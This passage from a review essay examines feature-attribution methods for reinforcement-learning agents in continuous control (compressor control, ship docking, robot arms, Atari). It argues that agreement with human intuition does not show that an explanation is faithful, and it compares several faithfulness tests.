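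The real arm partly resembles this case. In the earlier paper, the arm and the lever stood on the same wooden plate, so the lever's base could not move and the joint angles determined the distances. If the second study used the same setup, its background data had the same dependence. But the real arm has three joints and a nonlinear network, and the exceptions in the grasping event show that the ordering did not determine every comparison.

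The ordering is still physically reasonable, because moving a joint changes the distance. But the larger credit for the joint angles does not independently support the method, since it follows from an assumption the researchers supplied.

### Compressed air and the laws of physics

The agent in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* is easier to judge because most people can reason about air pressure. SHAP explains the sum of the agent's compressor setpoints, so a positive attribution means that a feature pushes the agent toward supplying more air.

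The researchers compared the attributions with physics and ordinary industrial control. Pressure shows the current balance between supply and demand, so it should matter most. Low pressure and a forecast of high demand should each raise the output, while high pressure should lower it.

The global analysis ranked pressure first in every configuration, usually followed by the forecast for the next five seconds. The second analysis plotted attributions against feature values. Pressure attributions fell almost linearly from positive to negative as pressure rose, and forecast attributions rose from negative to positive as the forecast increased. The third analysis broke down the attributions for nine cases, combining minimum, normal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% of demand. The signs at the extremes were again as expected.

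These are better checks than a general impression of a heat map, because a wrong sign would be obvious. Agreement between the three levels adds less evidence than it may seem to, since all three use SHAP on the same agent. The study also measured the agent's output directly while varying the forecast at fixed pressures from 7.9 to 8.3 bar. At lower pressures the output rose with demand, which supports the expected sign without relying on SHAP.

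A fourth SHAP analysis tracked the attributions over time while either demand or pressure rose and fell. In the pressure test, the attributions for pressure stayed positive. This is consistent with the earlier plots only if the pressure stayed in the range where more air is needed. The paper describes both results as physically plausible but doesn't explain how they are consistent with each other.

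### When a result looks wrong

The expectations counted for less when a result did not match them. For example, a switched-off fixed-speed compressor tended to lower the total output, although one might expect the agent to call for more air when a machine is off. The paper tentatively suggests that even this compressor's minimum output would be too much when demand is low, and says this explanation may need further investigation.

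The study also examined an agent after only five training iterations. SHAP ranked the level of one compressor above pressure and the forecast, and the paper concludes that attributions are informative only once the agent has learned a plausible strategy. This doesn't follow, because a barely trained network may really depend on the compressor level. The odd ranking would then be correct, and an engineer could use it to see that something is wrong with the agent. Detecting such problems is one of the main reasons to compute attributions.

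The comparison does show that the ranking changes with training, so it isn't simply a product of the method or the choice of features.

Comparing the attributions with the reward would also help. The paper's formula penalises energy use, excess pressure and frequent switching, but not low pressure. Taken literally, it would reward an agent for leaving every compressor off. The trained agent instead raises its output when pressure is low, so the training presumably included a limit or penalty that the formula omits. Engineers who judge only by physical plausibility would not notice this gap, because they would want the agent to behave this way anyway.

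The study reports no judgements from plant operators or other participants, but it still uses the plausible attributions to support deploying the agent in industry.

### Docking a ship

Explanations are harder to judge for ships than for compressors because several actions can produce the same movement. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) studies a PPO agent that docks a simulated vessel in Trondheim harbour. The agent sets five values: the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters at the back, and the force of a fixed thruster at the front. The state has nine features, including the distance to the berth, the speed and the nearest obstacle.

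Suppose the two rear thrusters are mounted symmetrically. If each pushes straight ahead with 50 kN, the total forward force is 100 kN. If each pushes with 100 kN, one at 60 degrees to the left and the other at 60 degrees to the right, the sideways forces cancel and the forward force is again 2 × 100 × cos 60° = 100 kN. Neither setting turns the ship. A captain can judge whether the ship should move forwards, but not whether a thruster's angle should be 0 or 60 degrees. If a thruster produces no force, its angle doesn't matter.

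Gjærum and colleagues therefore compare total forces and torque when they check how well a simpler model imitates the agent. The attributions, however, are still computed for the five separate outputs. They come from the simpler model, a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch. A feature's attribution is its weight times its value, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such terms:

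$$I_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

This gives the sign and relative size of an influence, but not its size in kilonewtons. A feature that contributes 1 kN out of 2 gets the same share as one that contributes 50 out of 100. A feature with the value zero gets no credit, so the explanation gives the distance to the berth no influence once the ship is there, even if the zero distance is why the ship stays. The best tree's average errors were between 1.3% and 2.2% of each output's range, but the original agent docked better than the trees.

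Gjærum and colleagues designed one display for developers and another for seafarers. Developers can study every feature and action in a simulator but may not know how a ship should behave. Seafarers know the ship but have to decide quickly whether to intervene. The seafarers' display groups the features into distance, velocity, obstacle and heading, and sums the absolute attributions over all five actions. This makes it quicker to read but removes the sign of each attribution, which seafarers could check most easily. Attributing the total forward force, sideways force and torque instead would keep the sign and match how people think about a ship's movement.

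They leave evaluation of the displays by developers and seafarers to future work. Other work on docking also compares methods. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* discusses the suitability of KernelSHAP, linear model trees and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), a master's thesis on SHAP and LIME, stresses that the captain needs to understand the system.

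### Participants other than the researchers

*ACTER* (2024) tested explanations of a driving agent on outside participants. Each participant saw examples of car crashes, learned to read one kind of explanation and answered ten test questions. Some explanations only identified the actions responsible for a crash, while others showed an alternative sequence of actions that could have changed the outcome. The alternative sequences made participants more confident, but did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. This shows why confidence ratings are a poor substitute for measuring understanding, although the study did not test feature attributions.

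For the discrete-action games in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether a saliency map matched their understanding and seemed reasonable. The same question would work for continuous control, but it measures only agreement. As with MsPacman, a prediction test would be more informative. Operators could predict, with and without seeing the attributions, whether a small rise in pressure would increase or decrease the compressors' output.

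People can also mark which parts of an image matter for a continuous-control task. In *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024), annotators clicked on the pixels they considered relevant to tasks such as opening a drawer with a robot arm. A network learned to predict these marks for new images, and the predicted maps then helped train the agent. The paper does not compare the maps with attributions, although the maps could serve as a reference for where an agent should look.

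Their results suggest some caution about using the marks that way. In four manipulation tasks, agents with an ordinary image network succeeded 46% of the time on average with full images and 36% when the map masked the image. Adding the map to the full image raised the average from 46% to 58%. The marked regions may leave out information useful for control, but masked images may also be harder to tell apart. With three training runs per task, the drop from 46% to 36% could also be chance.

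### A plausible explanation of the wrong thing

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with its own experiments, also use domain knowledge as a check. They trained agents on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, and on Lunar Lander. They then ranked the features by

$$\text{Importance}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial s'}{\partial s_i}\right|\right],$$

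where $s'$ is the next state predicted by a separate model of the environment. The angle of the pole came first in CartPole and the horizontal position came first in Lunar Lander. The survey says that these rankings match domain knowledge, and presents the method as a way to understand why an agent acts as it does.

But the formula measures how the current state affects the next state, not how it affects the agent's action. The environment model takes the action as an input, so the policy influences the ranking only through the states and actions that the formula averages over.

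Random attribution is also too weak a baseline. Across similar states, the method's attributions varied 82% less on average than random ones. But a method that explained nothing, and always gave every feature the same importance, would produce attributions that don't vary at all.

The experiment also does not test explanations of continuous actions. The survey describes the features as continuous, but the standard versions of both environments have discrete actions, with two directions for the cart and four engine commands for the lander. A version of Lunar Lander has continuous throttles, but the survey does not mention using it.

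In CartPole, the pole's tilt affects how fast it falls at the next step, whatever the agent does. An agent that ignored the tilt and always pushed the cart left could therefore get the same plausible feature ranking as one that balances the pole.

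## Whether agreement with intuition shows that an explanation is correct

The CartPole ranking was plausible but not faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes faithfulness as whether an attribution reflects what the model does, rather than what a human would do with the same input. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible.

Researchers who cite agreement with intuition as evidence of correctness rely on an argument that they rarely spell out:

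1. People know which features matter for the task.
2. A competent agent relies on the same features.
3. Therefore, an attribution that names those features is correct.

People use feature attribution because they are unsure which features an agent relies on. An attribution can reduce that doubt only if the method would have given a different result for an agent that relied on other features.

Suppose an engineer is 70% sure that a Pong agent tracks the ball. If an attribution method highlights the ball for 90% of agents that track it and 30% of agents that don't, seeing the ball highlighted raises the engineer's confidence to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.09) = 87.5%. If the method highlights the ball for 90% of both kinds of agent, the engineer's confidence should stay at 70%, even if the map looks sensible.

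### Where the argument fails

People can be wrong about what matters. Most drivers would probably say that a car needs all the lines on the road, but Yang and colleagues' agent earned about the same return without the yellow line. In the lever study, it may also have been wrong to expect the joint angles to rank high.

Agents can also succeed by using other cues. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good estimate of the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO agents whose importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as a human player would expect. But these agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. According to *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), such an agent can reach the maximum score, so its performance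 does not reveal the shortcut either.

To expose shortcuts like this, Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, which alters the memory of Atari games while they run. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball approaches the agent. This should make the game no harder for a person, but the agents do worse. Across 17 games, every type of agent did worse on the variations overall, although IMPALA agents still scored above human experts on average. In a study with 128 people, the participants adapted far better than the agents. A lower score alone doesn't identify the cue an agent was using, since any unfamiliar situation might worsen its performance. The Pong version is more informative because it specifically breaks the link between the opponent and the ball.

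The map correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but the highlighted ball is not evidence that the agent tracks the ball. With conditional replacement, the ball would get credit even if the network used only the paddle, just as the rain got credit when the vehicle used only information about the road.

Finally, a method can highlight sensible features regardless of what the agent computes. Moving and brightly coloured objects attract human attention and often matter in a game, so a method that simply responds to conspicuous objects will look plausible. Guo and colleagues' maps somewhat resembled human gaze even before the agents had learned anything.

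### The best defence of intuition

Intuition is more reliable in small tasks that the agent has solved. If a vehicle always swerves to the open side of an obstacle, and only one feature shows which side is open, the vehicle must be using that feature, as a person would. This inference fails if a second feature carries the same information, as the opponent's paddle does in Pong. It also establishes only that the feature matters, not whether its attribution should be 0.4 or 0.5.

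Another defence is that explanations are for people, so people have to understand them. This is a good reason to test comprehension, but a person can understand an incorrect explanation. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to predict the outputs of classifiers for tabular data, such as measurements of wine, while thinking aloud. When the students had signed attributions, they all added up the evidence for each class, often looking only at the largest bars, and chose the class with more.

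People can predict an agent's choice by adding up the SHAP attributions, because these sum to the difference between the output and its baseline. The total would be the same if one feature's credit were given to another, so people can predict the choice correctly even when attributions are assigned to the wrong features. A better test would be to ask people what the agent will do after a particular feature changes, without showing them the new attributions.

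### Forty-six claims about Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen's *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), the best-known critique of intuitive explanations for agents, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used a saliency map as evidence about an agent. All 46 were claims that the agent was focusing on the highlighted regions, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with additional experiments. In one of these, researchers who suspected that a MsPacman agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent did not eat it. Some of the other claims are hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

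Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own rather than each of the 46 claims. They formed these hypotheses from the saliency maps of agents they had trained to play Breakout and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. To test them, they changed the state of the game, for example by moving the bricks in Breakout. Unlike blurring part of the image, this produces a screen that the game could generate.

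| Hypothesis | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent recognises a tunnel in the bricks and aims at it | Shift or mirror the bricks, sometimes with the ball and paddle | The saliency of the tunnel depended on its position on the screen |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Fix, reset, randomise or count down the score | Rewards changed by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed similar |
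| The Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or farther away | Distance had almost no effect on an enemy's saliency |

Atrey and colleagues confirmed none of the three hypotheses and concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. The Breakout result is weaker than it looks because they measured the tunnel's saliency, not whether the agent still aimed at it. The agent may have learned to aim only at tunnels in the part of the wall where it usually digs, in which case the hypothesis would be too general but not entirely wrong.

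The Amidar score result partly supports the saliency maps. The maps gave the displayed score high saliency, and changing the score affected the agent's rewards, so the agent's actions did depend on it. The maps were therefore faithful on this point, even though the high saliency looked like a mistake because a human player doesn't need the score to choose a path. They did not show how the agent used the score or how much a given change to it would harm the agent's performance.

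Some of the statistics in Atrey and colleagues' appendix contradict their main text. They say that the correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency was insignificant for all but one of the changes to the score. In the appendix, however, three of the four correlations for the maps that mask whole objects were significant, though weak, at no more than 0.27. They also report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency in the blur-based maps, but the correlations in the appendix range from −0.19 to −0.32 during normal play, so closer enemies were somewhat more salient. Moving the enemies did not consistently reproduce this pattern, which still supports the view that distance was not the cause.

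No published replication of these experiments seems to exist. HackAtari also changes the state of the game, but measures the agent's performance instead of its saliency. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, address the more basic problem that nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that supports gradients, so researchers can compare attributions with a mechanism they know completely.

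In Space Invaders, for example, they computed how the joystick affects the screen. The plain gradient was zero everywhere, as if the joystick did nothing, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. When they smoothed this step, the gradient fell entirely on the cannon. They know how the console works, so they can tell that the second result is correct. So far, they have explained only the console, not an agent playing on it, and have not ranked any attribution methods.

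### Randomising the network

According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement. But nobody can directly observe a network's reasons, so every test of faithfulness is indirect.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces the network's weights with random numbers and recomputes the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they depend little on what the network has learned. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied this test to 1,000 states per game. The CartPole ranking would fail it, because the formula gives the same result for any policy when the states and actions are fixed. Passing the test shows only that the attributions depend on the weights, not that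 they are correct.

With discrete actions, the tester has to explain the same action before and after randomisation, because the randomised network may select a different one. With continuous actions, the tester explains the same action component, but the scale of the attributions can change. If a trained agent's steering is at its limit, tanh makes the gradients tiny, while a randomised network's may be much larger. The attributions would then differ even if the features kept the same order of importance, so comparing rankings or rescaled values is better.

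### Removing the top-ranked features

Other tests change the features with the highest attributions and measure how the output changes. Deletion tests remove these features from the full state, while insertion tests add them to an empty state. The 2021 Atari benchmark used only insertion because deletion is too similar to the way perturbation methods compute their maps.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is sufficiency, which measures how much the output falls when only the named features remain and should be low for a faithful explanation. Another is comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls when those features are removed and should be high.

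Suppose a vehicle turns right with probability 0.3 when it observes nothing. Observing the arrow, the distance or both raises that probability by 0.4, and observing a clear lane raises it by 0.3. One explanation attributes the turn to the arrow, and another attributes it to the clear lane.

| Explanation names | Probability with only that feature | Probability without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
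|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Clear lane | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The arrow ranks higher on sufficiency, while the clear lane ranks higher on comprehensiveness because the distance can replace the arrow. Neither result is a measurement error, since the two criteria measure different things.

A fall in a discrete action's probability means less support for that action, but a change in a steering angle can't be read this way. If removing a feature changes the angle from 10 degrees to either 4 or 16, the size of the change is the same, and the tester has to decide whether its direction matters. Shanklin and colleagues limit their analysis to outputs where a higher value means more support, and note that other regression settings would require such a decision.

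### Changed choices and action error

The simplest deletion test for discrete actions counts how often the agent's choice changes. For continuous actions, the test usually measures the action error, such as the squared difference between the old and new actions. The example controller with $u = 2x_1 + x_2$ shows the weakness of each test. In state (1, 1), the discrete version turns right because $u$ is positive, and the continuous version outputs $u$ as a steering angle in degrees. Suppose the continuous version also brakes at $0.5x_2$. The table shows what happens when one feature is set to its average of 0.

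| Feature removed | Choice changes? | Probability of right (sigmoid) | Steering | Braking | Squared error, degrees | Squared error, radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | No | 0.95 to 0.73 | 3° to 1° | 0.5 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.001 |
| $x_2$ | No | 0.95 to 0.88 | 3° to 2° | 0.5 to 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Counting changed choices gives an effect of zero for both features, because $u$ stays above the decision boundary at 0. Measured by the probabilities, both features matter, and $x_1$ matters more. Both also have an effect when measured by the action error, but changing the steering from degrees to radians reverses their ranking.

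The same limitation affects a check by Chen and colleagues, whose voting method ignores distant food in Pac-Man. To support this rule, they changed all the features at a given distance from the agent and counted how often its action changed. Across 6,000 states, changing distant features rarely changed its action. This is evidence from the network itself, not just from knowledge of the game. But it doesn't show that distant food has no influence, because the food may shift the Q-values without changing which one is highest.

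Rescaling the action components solves the problem of units, but a numerically small change can still be important. One of the 46 claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey comes from a thesis on a car-racing agent with continuous actions. Hiding parts of the image changed the agent's actions very little. The thesis suggests that the numerically small difference between not braking and braking at 0.3 can have large consequences on the road.

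### Loss of return

Measuring the loss of return avoids both problems, because the return has the same units whether actions are discrete or continuous. The tester removes the top-ranked features, lets the agent continue acting, and compares its return with the return from normal play.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, did this for a policy that controls a simulated robot arm in 30 tasks. Its inputs are two camera views, the arm's own sensors and a written instruction. They divided each task into phases and treated each input in each phase as a feature. One method ranked these features by their contribution to task success, and another by how much the action changed immediately. Kim and Park then removed the top one to five features and scored each ranking by the resulting loss of success, with higher scores being better. Ranking by success scored 0.81, ranking by action change 0.67,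 and a random ranking 0.28.

The comparison favours the method that ranks by success, because the test also measures success. It shows that a large immediate change in the action is an imperfect guide to what the task requires, but the ranking by action change may still describe the actions correctly. An agent may also make up for missing information. In some of Kim and Park's tests, later inputs allowed the arm to complete the task even though it did not go back to its original path. The return can therefore stay the same even if a feature strongly affects the actions, as happens with the road sign at the first junction.

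### The "agreement" metric

Chen and colleagues evaluate their method with a metric called agreement, which has nothing to do with agreement between an explanation and people. It is the share of states in which the action reconstructed from the attributions is the agent's own top-rated action:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathbb{1}\big\{\arg\max_a Q(s,a) = \hat f(G(s))\big\}\Big]$$

Here $G(s)$ contains the action label of each feature and $\hat f$ is the voting rule. In most of their tests, hiding one feature at a time gave higher agreement than gradient methods. People still influence the score indirectly, through the distance measure in the voting rule. Chen and colleagues also report the agreement for the distance limit that gave the best result, which may inflate the scores somewhat.

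High agreement does not show that the attributions are correct. A method could label every feature with the action the agent is about to take. The vote would then match the agent 100% of the time, but the labels would give no information about individual features. A similar measure used by Qian and colleagues, the share of states in which their substitute and the original policy choose the same action, has a similar limitation. In ordinary Pong, a substitute that follows the opponent's paddle could choose the same action in almost every state as an agent that follows the ball.

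For continuous actions, two outputs are almost never exactly equal, so the metric needs a tolerance or an average error. The result then depends on the units and on how large a difference the tester accepts.

### When an explanation looks wrong

An attribution can be surprising because the agent relies on a bad cue, the method is wrong, or people expected the wrong thing. For example, engineers might expect lane markings to matter most to a vehicle's steering, but the explanation attributes 3 degrees of the steering to the shadow of a crash barrier.

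They can start by removing the shadow in a simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. If the steering changes by about 3 degrees, the vehicle does use the shadow. If it hardly changes, the method may be wrong, or it may use conditional replacement, which can give the shadow credit for information that the network doesn't use. The lane markings may also provide the same information as the shadow, so the engineers should test removing both together as well.

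If the vehicle does use the shadow, the engineers still need to find out whether it should. They can move the sun to shift the shadow without changing the road. If the vehicle then leaves its lane, the fault is in the agent, even if it drove perfectly during training. If it still drives well, they can train several new agents without shadows. If these are consistently worse at judging their distance from the barrier, the shadow provided useful information and the engineers' expectation was wrong.
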